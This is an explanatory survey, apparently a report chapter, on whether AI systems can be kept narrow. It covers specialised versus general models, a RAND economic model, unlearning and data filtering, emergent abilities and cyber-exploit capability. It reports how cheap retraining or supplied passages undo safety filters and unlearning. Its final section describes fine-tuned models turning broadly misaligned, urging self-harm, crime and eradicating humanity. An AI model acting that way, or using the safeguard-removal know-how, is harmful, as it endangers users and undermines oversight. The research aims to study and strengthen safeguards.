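DeepMind had given that version of Gemini extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about how to approach IMO problems, so it was not quite an off-the-shelf general model. General models without such preparation did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, reported scores below 40% on the same olympiad, while Gemini's 35 points amount to 83%. At that stage developers still had good reason to specialise, though the best starting point was already a general model.

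By 2026 there was less reason to build specialised systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2024, two purpose-built systems had needed days to win silver. Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports a perfect 42 for dots-note-3.0, the lightest in a family of models from a Chinese social media company. Cheap general models were also good enough for gold. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a trial of eight models on the 2026 problems, in which graders did not know which model had written each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents.

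Builders can prepare a system for a known contest, but research problems are often not known in advance, and a narrow system for a given problem may not exist. The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows with the network but stays below five for any network anyone could build. The practical gain is small, but closing the gap had been a major open problem for decades.

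The three researchers said, in a statement quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that the algorithm's main ideas came from OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. No specialised system competed here, so this result can't show which kind is better. It does show that a laboratory with only narrow systems has nothing to use on a problem that nobody foresaw, which is a different drawback of narrowness. The algorithm itself does one thing, like the program that solves Rubik's Cube, and anyone can now run it without the model.

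Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) say in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones. They add that most specialised models are general models with further training, though they allow for notable exceptions. These exceptions matter to the narrowness argument because they are where an owner might keep a system narrow without losing competence.

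### Where specialised systems have kept their lead

Chess is the clearest exception. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and scores them with a small neural network trained only on billions of chess positions. A language model that works through a game in words can consider only a tiny fraction as many. If the language model can run software, it will play best by running Stockfish. The combination plays chess as well as Stockfish does and can also do everything else the language model can.

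Protein structure prediction is similar. AlphaFold 2, which clearly outperformed its rivals in the field's main blind test in 2020, was trained on about 170,000 laboratory-measured structures from a public archive. Its successor AlphaFold 3 and competitors such as the open-source Boltz models also learn from molecular data rather than from general text. General models have begun to use these systems as tools. For example, Google's AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, can call on AlphaFold.

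In weather forecasting, specialised AI systems compete mainly with physics simulations, not general assistants. DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023) on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and beat the leading European simulation on about 90% of the measures DeepMind compared. The European forecasting centre put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025. These models take in a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and predict its values some hours ahead. A general assistant can fetch and explain the forecast, but has no obvious advantage in producing it.

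Driving is a less certain case. Michaud and colleagues cite it as a field where builders can succeed without training on a broad body of text, and a car also has to react within a fraction of a second. In 2024, Waymo, a leading driverless taxi company, built an experimental driving system called EMMA on top of Gemini. EMMA drove well in tests on recorded data, but it could take in only a few camera frames at a time, didn't use the car's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025, Waymo described its driving software as having a fast component that combines the sensor readings and a slower one, trained using Gemini, that interprets rare and confusing scenes. Knowledge of the world beyond roads helps with a scene such as a car on fire ahead. Waymo's product therefore has a single job, but some of its ability comes from a general model.

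These cases suggest that specialised systems hold their lead where clean data is plentiful and inputs always come in the same form, as in chess, proteins and weather. Speed also favours them where a program has to repeat the same calculation millions of times, or where a slow answer is useless. Fixed inputs are probably the most important factor. Contest programming has thousands of past problems and automatic marking, but each new problem is a page of prose about an unfamiliar situation, and general models caught up quickly. Driving has enormous amounts of data and needs very fast responses, but cars keep encountering scenes that nobody has recorded, and Waymo turned to Gemini for help with those.

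Premise 3 therefore holds up better for a structure predictor than for a system that reads free text. The predictor's owner has little reason to replace it with something broader, but does have a reason to connect it to a general model, which can choose what to run and interpret the results. The safety case would then have to cover both systems together. By contrast, the owner of a specialised programming or mathematics system may find that next year's general model does the same job for less money.

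Scores like these are evidence of firms' incentive to choose one system over another, but they don't measure what firms actually choose. A hospital may keep an older system because the staff know it or because a replacement would need new approval. A retailer may switch to a general model that scores no better because it is easier to buy.

### RAND's model of a world limited to tools

Benchmarks measure what is lost by keeping AI narrow one task at a time. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate this loss for a whole advanced economy between 2025 and 2045 by comparing two extremes. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do both independently, and people can make more of these systems by building more computers.

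The difference comes down to one term in the formula for what the economy produces:

Tool World: Y = K⁰·³⁵ × (A × H)⁰·⁶⁵

Agent World: Y = K⁰·³⁵ × (A × (H + ωN))⁰·⁶⁵

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and N is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of ω people. If agents supplied as much labour as the human workforce, the bracket would double and output would rise by 57% (2⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.57), with everything else unchanged.

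A second effect comes through research, which raises A. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so it takes more and more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, the agents are researchers themselves, and their number can grow far faster than the human population, which Sytsma assumes will grow by 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

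Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% in a world without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times the size of Tool World's, though a minority of runs with explosive growth raise this average. Compounding the average growth rates over 20 years gives a ratio of about 2.1, and compounding the median rates (2.0% and 4.6%) gives about 1.7. Even at the lowest of these ratios, income in Tool World would be about 40% lower than in Agent World.

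Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from the assumptions. Human population growth limits Tool World by definition, while every agent in Agent World is at least as productive as an average worker and can substitute for one perfectly. Existing studies suggest that AI and workers complement each other, and if that continued, a shortage of people would slow Agent World too. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition causes no unemployment or unrest.

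The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma let this vary by a factor of 1,000 because there is no direct evidence about it. The share of national income that goes into computers and the agents' skill at research also make a large difference. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, though only by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

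Economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, while those where agents made up more than 90% eventually grew far faster. If that is right, a compromise that keeps people in most research jobs would give up most of the benefit, and there would be constant pressure to use more agents. Gwern made a similar argument about the person who checks a machine's decisions.

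The model is less informative about narrow *capability*. Sytsma describes Tool World as having narrow, specialised systems, but his equations only distinguish AI that can work without a person from AI that can't. A very broad model that only advised people would fit Tool World just as well. His figures are therefore closer to an estimate of what is lost by keeping AI's authority narrow when AI can already do everything a human worker can.

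Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for the lost income. It would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual output in 2025, with the lower figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe. The estimate covers only the years to 2045, however, and would grow if the two economies kept diverging. It also assumes a planner who weighs the gains and losses of a whole society. A company that gives its product more autonomy keeps the extra revenue, while much of the harm from an accident may fall on other people, so the company could find the change worthwhile in cases where Sytsma's planner would not.

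## Experiments on building a model that has only the wanted skills

The most direct support for premise 2 (this system lacks the ability or power) is a model that truly lacks the unwanted skill. Developers can try to build one by training it only on material from one field, by training it on broad material with the dangerous parts left out, or by training a general model and then removing what they don't want. A general model with one subject missing still has wide abilities, so few people would call it narrow. But a single gap can be enough to rule out a particular harm, if that harm requires the missing knowledge and the model doesn't regain it.

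### Training on one field alone

Some skills may be very hard to learn without others. A child who can't add will struggle with long multiplication, no matter how many worked examples they see. Michaud and colleagues tested whether neural networks have the same difficulty, using an artificial task based on *parity*, which is whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

A small version of the task has three control bits and nine task bits. Subtask A covers the first three task bits, B the next three and C the last three. The control bits show which subtasks are switched on. The right answer is 1 if the bits those subtasks cover contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task bits are 101 100 111:

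| Control bits | Subtasks on | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | B | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | C | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | A, B and C | 101 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

In training, the network gets only the rows of bits and the right answers, so it has to work out which positions matter. The composite task in the last row is much easier for a network that can already do A, B and C, because it can combine their answers (0, 1 and 1 contain two 1s, so the answer is 0) instead of finding all nine positions at once.

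The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. When the training mix included the four simpler subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples.

Parity is an extreme case, partly because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Even a network that tracks 15 of the 16 positions does no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer about half the time. Most real skills are more useful when partly learned. Someone who knows half the grammar of a language, for example, can already read a fair amount. Michaud and colleagues call their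 own task fairly contrived.

The extra training that helped covered only the four direct components of the target task. The result therefore supports training on a skill's prerequisites, which may be much narrower than training on everything. But nobody has a list of the prerequisites for, say, good Python programming, and broad training is a convenient way to cover the ones nobody has identified.

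Training an image generator on one field seems to weaken it only modestly within that field. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) divided a standard photograph collection into 131 classes of dogs and related animals and 869 classes of everything else. They trained one image generator on the dogs alone and another on the whole collection. When prompted for a particular dog, the dogs-only model produced a recognisable example 79% of the time, against 83% for the full model. Its pictures were noticeably less varied, scoring 0.56 against 0.71 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1. But it almost never produced an object from the other classes, while the full model did so for 56% of the prompts that called for one. Premise 2 holds here in the most straightforward way, with a loss of accuracy and variety that some owners would accept.

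The same team's alternative design regains some of the lost quality. It trains on all the photographs but splits the model into branches. One branch learns what the restricted objects look like, while a shared branch learns lighting, poses and backgrounds from every picture. The developer deletes the restricted branch before anyone uses the model. After this deletion, the generator produced the right dog 91% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.60, and still almost never produced a restricted object. However, the developer has to know in advance which objects to restrict.

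### Cutting a general model down

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can try to extract a narrow model afterwards. They can distil the general model into a small one for the chosen task, or they can use *pruning*, which deletes parts of the general model. To decide which parts to delete, Michaud and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the error on the wanted task changed. They then deleted the neurons that made the least difference and trained the network a little more to repair the damage.

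Pruning would easily produce a narrow model if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether skills separate this way, the researchers trained networks on two separate composite parity tasks, then pruned them to keep only one. In some networks the unwanted task disappeared. In others, even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted task, a little further training brought back part of the unwanted one. The outcome depended heavily on the random numbers from which training started, so a developer would have to test each pruned network.

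A *sparsity penalty* made the separation much cleaner. The penalty is

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

where each group g holds the weights θᵢ attached to one neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and 4, for example, adds √(9 + 16) = 5. The researchers kept training the network on the wanted task alone, minimising the usual error plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a neuron's contribution from 1 to 0 saves as much as shrinking it from 5 to 4, so the pressure doesn't ease off as a neuron gets weaker. Neurons that do little for the wanted task therefore tend to shrink to nothing. After this treatment, the researchers could prune more heavily, and in the network they examined they could not bring back the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

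On less artificial problems, the researchers mainly tested how efficiently each method makes a small model. They took a network that recognised handwritten digits and tried to make a small one for even digits only. Pruning needed less data than distillation to reach 97% accuracy at a given size. It also worked when the network had fewer than 25 neurons in its hidden layers, which the other methods could not do reliably.

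They then tried to specialise Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, in predicting Python code. Pruning it and training it further again worked better than distillation or training a new model from scratch, but the choice of what to prune hardly mattered. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After about 5,400 steps of further training, the model with carefully chosen deletions was back to the original's error of about 1.3, and a model with random deletions reached 1.301.

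One interpretation is that a language model has no separate set of Python neurons, so pruning can't cut out everything else. Another is that the researchers pruned the wrong parts. Testing every part individually would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut to estimate each part's importance. The estimates agreed fairly well with direct tests for neurons (a correlation of 0.80), but barely agreed for the channels between layers (0.05). The researchers say a more sophisticated pruning method might do better.

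A bigger limitation for premise 2 is that the pruned language models were never tested outside Python. The experiment therefore shows how to get a smaller model that is good at Python, but not whether that model has lost other skills, such as chemistry. The sparsity penalty, which removed the unwanted skill in the parity networks, was also less efficient on Llama than plain pruning followed by more training, so a company that only wanted a cheap Python model would have little reason to use the penalty.

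Michaud and colleagues connect these experiments to the open question of where a general model's wide range of abilities comes from. If it comes from a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy out the few they want. If it comes from a single general method of solving problems, a strong narrow model could be much harder to make.

### Unlearning a chosen skill

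*Unlearning* means changing a finished model so that it loses one skill or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove school mathematics, Python programming and individual human languages. Their best method cut performance on the target skill by more than 80%. For most target skills, performance on other skills fell by less than 10%. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

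The method recognises when the model is about to use the skill. The researchers fed a model many mathematics questions and recorded the activity of its neurons. They drew a box around the typical pattern, extending a set number of standard deviations in each direction. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. When a new question falls inside the box, the software replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid.

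So the model can still do mathematics, and anyone who can edit the software can delete the check. For the safety argument, this counts as narrow use, even though the check is inside the model.

Other unlearning methods change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A common one, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model until its internal response to text on the unwanted subject resembles a fixed random pattern, while keeping its responses to other text steady. This does more than hide an answer, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier safeguards of this general kind in *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that further training could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, often fewer.

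Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded in early 2026 that unlearning can make a model substantially safer, but that current methods can fail under pressure and damage abilities they were meant to leave alone. Li and colleagues found a possible reason for the damage. In one small model, the same neurons responded to programming keywords and to numbers, so deleting those neurons to remove one skill would harm the other.

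### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject for longer if it had never learned it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (also called weights) on 550 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. For one of the models, they first removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them probably harmless.

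The filtered model did no better than chance when judging possible answers to questions about the subject one at a time. On a multiple-choice version, it did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. The target was not very demanding, though, because they had trained the unfiltered model only until it got half the questions right on a standard four-option test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they excluded many of the easily guessed questions.

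Filtering whole documents is crude, because a mostly harmless article may include one paragraph of medical advice. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and caused no measurable loss in other subjects.

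The factor of 7,000 is a large effect, and it grew with the size of the model, but it is less dramatic than it sounds because enormous increases in computing produce fairly small improvements in prediction. The software that labelled tokens as medical was wrong about 11% of the time, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. Developers could compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but the model would then lose more of its other knowledge.

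Filtering also works inside a narrow field, where the wanted and unwanted skills are closely related. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left data on many viruses out of training as a safeguard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

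Making a model bigger normally improves its predictions of how mutations affect a protein. For viral proteins, the filtered models got only 36% of the improvement that the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and performance on some others barely changed. So a model already limited to biology can be narrowed further to only some biological skills, but a developer would have to check each group of viruses separately.

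Filtering training data seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. Bengio and colleagues agree that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This makes filtering less useful for preventing loss of human control, because deception is harder to remove from training data than virology is.

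*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that some harmful skills are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer networks is to defending them. It also leaves open whether harmful abilities can emerge from harmless data. If they can, even a perfect filter would not be enough.

### How long the gap lasts

Premise 3 requires the missing skill to stay missing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared how well several methods achieve this, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. Besides filtering and RMU, they tested a method that suppresses the subject throughout training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents.

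They then trained each finished model on medical articles until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table below covers models of about one billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher each model's error on exam questions was than the unfiltered model's before this retraining.

| Method | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology | Retraining needed to restore medicine |
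|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

The model treated with RMU did worst on medical questions, so it would have looked the safest in a test at release. Yet it needed only about 1.5 times as much retraining as the model treated with filtering alone. How little a model appears to know is evidently a poor guide to how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found a similar result at 1.8 billion parameters, where undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token filtering.

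Suppression lasted about 20 times as long as filtering documents and did relatively little harm to the model's performance in biology. But it lasted only 2.09 million tokens of retraining, which is about 0.01% of the model's original training and far less than the 300 million tokens over which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models continued to show resistance. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which probably improves quickly as it picks up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions.

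How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own computers and doesn't offer retraining to customers, outsiders can't restore the missing skill by retraining. The skill then stays missing until the company itself restores it, possibly by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, those built on filtered data still lacked the removed knowledge, but a safeguard they had added after training quickly stopped working. That failure is a serious weakness in a product that gets regular updates.

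Further training on closely related material can partly undo even filtering. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered protein model more training on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still lagged behind it. But a safety case usually concerns what a system can do in absolute terms, and here a harmless-looking update restored much of the missing skill.

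An owner can also supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the forbidden subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so connecting such a model to a search engine could undo much of the filter's effect. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find the passage directly, so the model may add little. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for tasks that require combining many technical sources. Some safeguards added after training stopped the models from using such passages, which is a good reason to combine them with filtering. However, no combination resisted both retraining and a supplied passage.

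Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the right data and modest technical skill can retrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of restoring the viral skills at under $80, even for their largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can't recall published weights or make users install a fix. A single person who restores the skill can also share the result, so how long the gap lasts depends on the most determined user.

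O'Brien and colleagues think that data, rather than computing, may be the main obstacle to retraining. The harmless stand-in data they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous data should be harder to assemble. This is a fair point for knowledge that few people have written down, but it offers little protection for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

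A larger release provides some evidence on the other side. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI used some of these techniques in its public gpt-oss models, then tried retraining them for harmful purposes. OpenAI reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This result is more relevant to a safety case than prediction error on medical articles, because it concerns whether retraining reached a particular level of danger. But it doesn't rule out a better attempt by someone else, and the weights will still be available when methods improve.

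It is unclear whether unwanted skills will be harder to restore in larger models. The protein models needed more retraining to restore as they grew, and suppression also lasted longer in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, the retraining needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. Among the filtering experiments that report how much retraining was needed, the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than many of the general models companies now build products on.

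## Experiments on what a model learns beyond its training task

Even if a developer keeps a skill out of the training data, the model might pick it up while learning something else. Training can change a model's *abilities* (what it can do) and its *dispositions* (how it tends to behave when it could do several things). If the model gains an unexpected ability, premise 2 (that the system lacks the ability or power) may be false. An unexpected disposition matters most for narrow use, where the safety case relies on the model following its instructions.

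### Video generators that solve mazes

Veo 3, a Google model, turns a written description and an optional first picture into a short video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could also solve visual problems without further training. For a maze, they supplied a picture with a red circle at the start and a green one at the end, and told the model to slide the red circle along the white path. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. The table shows four of the measured tasks, with the best result from ten attempts.

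| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the edges in a photograph (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised system |
| Colouring in each separate object (overlap from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture without losing any | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

A single attempt usually did worse. Veo 3 also did worse than chance on puzzles about reflected and rotated shapes, and failed to show how to fold laundry. Some of its successes may come from a language model, which Google's service uses to rewrite each instruction before passing it to the video model. The researchers think the language model probably solved the Sudokus. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video model seems to have solved those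 itself.

The most worrying result for premise 2 is how much the prompt's wording affected the model's performance. When the model had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. A tester who chose a bad prompt could have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what the model can do.

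The maze result is relevant to premise 3, that the system will continue to lack the ability. Google announced Veo 3 only about half a year after Veo 2, and the skill appeared without any change in the model's intended purpose.

### Whether training on mathematics improves other skills

Developers often train language models on mathematics because a computer can easily check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 such models and found that for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so they ran a controlled comparison of methods.

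Researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and trained two copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test (% correct) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
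|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. The model trained by imitation also became much worse at following instructions. Consistent with these results, imitation changed the models' internal activity considerably more than reinforcement learning did.

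Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning how to take a test. A base model often fails to give an answer in the expected form, and almost any training on questions and answers would help. On a set of planning problems, the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. The losses could also be superficial, as with the unlearned skills that a little retraining restored. The low scores after imitation are therefore weak evidence that the model has become narrower. Anyone writing a safety case for a specialised model would need to know how its maker trained it as well as what the training data contained.

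### How Anthropic's Mythos model learned to hack

The most consequential report of transfer from programming concerns computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

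Anthropic gave the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

The word "explicitly" matters because a model can read a lot about security flaws in public code and documentation without anyone setting out to teach it hacking. The developer is also explaining its own model, without comparing it to one that had less training in programming, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than the controlled study of mathematics. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly credits the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". The explanation is plausible, because a programmer has to understand how someone could trigger a flaw to repair it properly, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the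 model better at both patching and exploiting. A company that wants a model that is excellent at fixing bugs may therefore have trouble getting one that can't attack anything.

Outside groups agree that Mythos Preview was a real advance, but differ on which skills improved. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen security tests and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Those tests mostly measure writing exploits, and the evidence on finding flaws is less clear because companies were spending far more on searching at the same time. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The UK government's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

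### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether abilities really appear this abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, premise 3 is weaker, because tests on the current version of a product would give little warning about what the next version can do.

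Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the tests, according to the summary in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024). For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

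| Steps right (p) | Whole tasks right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. At 60%, a test of 100 such tasks would more often than not record no successes. The tester might then report that the model lacks the ability, even though it already gets most of the steps right.

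The all-or-nothing column is the better measure of present danger, because a thief who gets nine-tenths of the way into a bank account has stolen nothing. But the steps column is more useful to an owner who wants to know how close the next version might come to succeeding.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a security test that records partial progress as well as full control. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks for 16 capabilities on the way to full control. Every model tested could at least reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 got any further inside the protective barrier around V8's memory. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so even once under the same conditions. Results for full control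 alone would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview. The intermediate results gave some warning that models were getting closer, but did not indicate when one would succeed.

Some jumps in ability remain even with better scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* describes a retrieval task in which a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve each level of difficulty. Similarly, in the parity task, a network gained nothing from finding most but not all of the relevant positions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that finer scores remove some jumps but leave others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two distinct groups.

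Measuring intermediate steps helps forecast when a system will stop being narrow, but the forecasts can be wrong. Someone also has to think of the ability in advance and list its steps. This is feasible for hacking, which security researchers have studied for decades, but much harder for abilities nobody expects. For example, few people testing a video generator would have started by checking whether it could solve mazes.

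### How training on bad code can make a model malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

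*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two controls. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the request gave a harmless educational reason. The second control suggests that the model was learning something about the kind of assistant that would hand over bad code without a warning, rather than just learning to write bad code.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model in the original experiment misbehaved 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

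Training on wrong advice can also make a model broadly misaligned, as training on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wrote sets of correct and incorrect advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across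 several models and subjects after training on bad data, and very few misaligned answers after training on good data.

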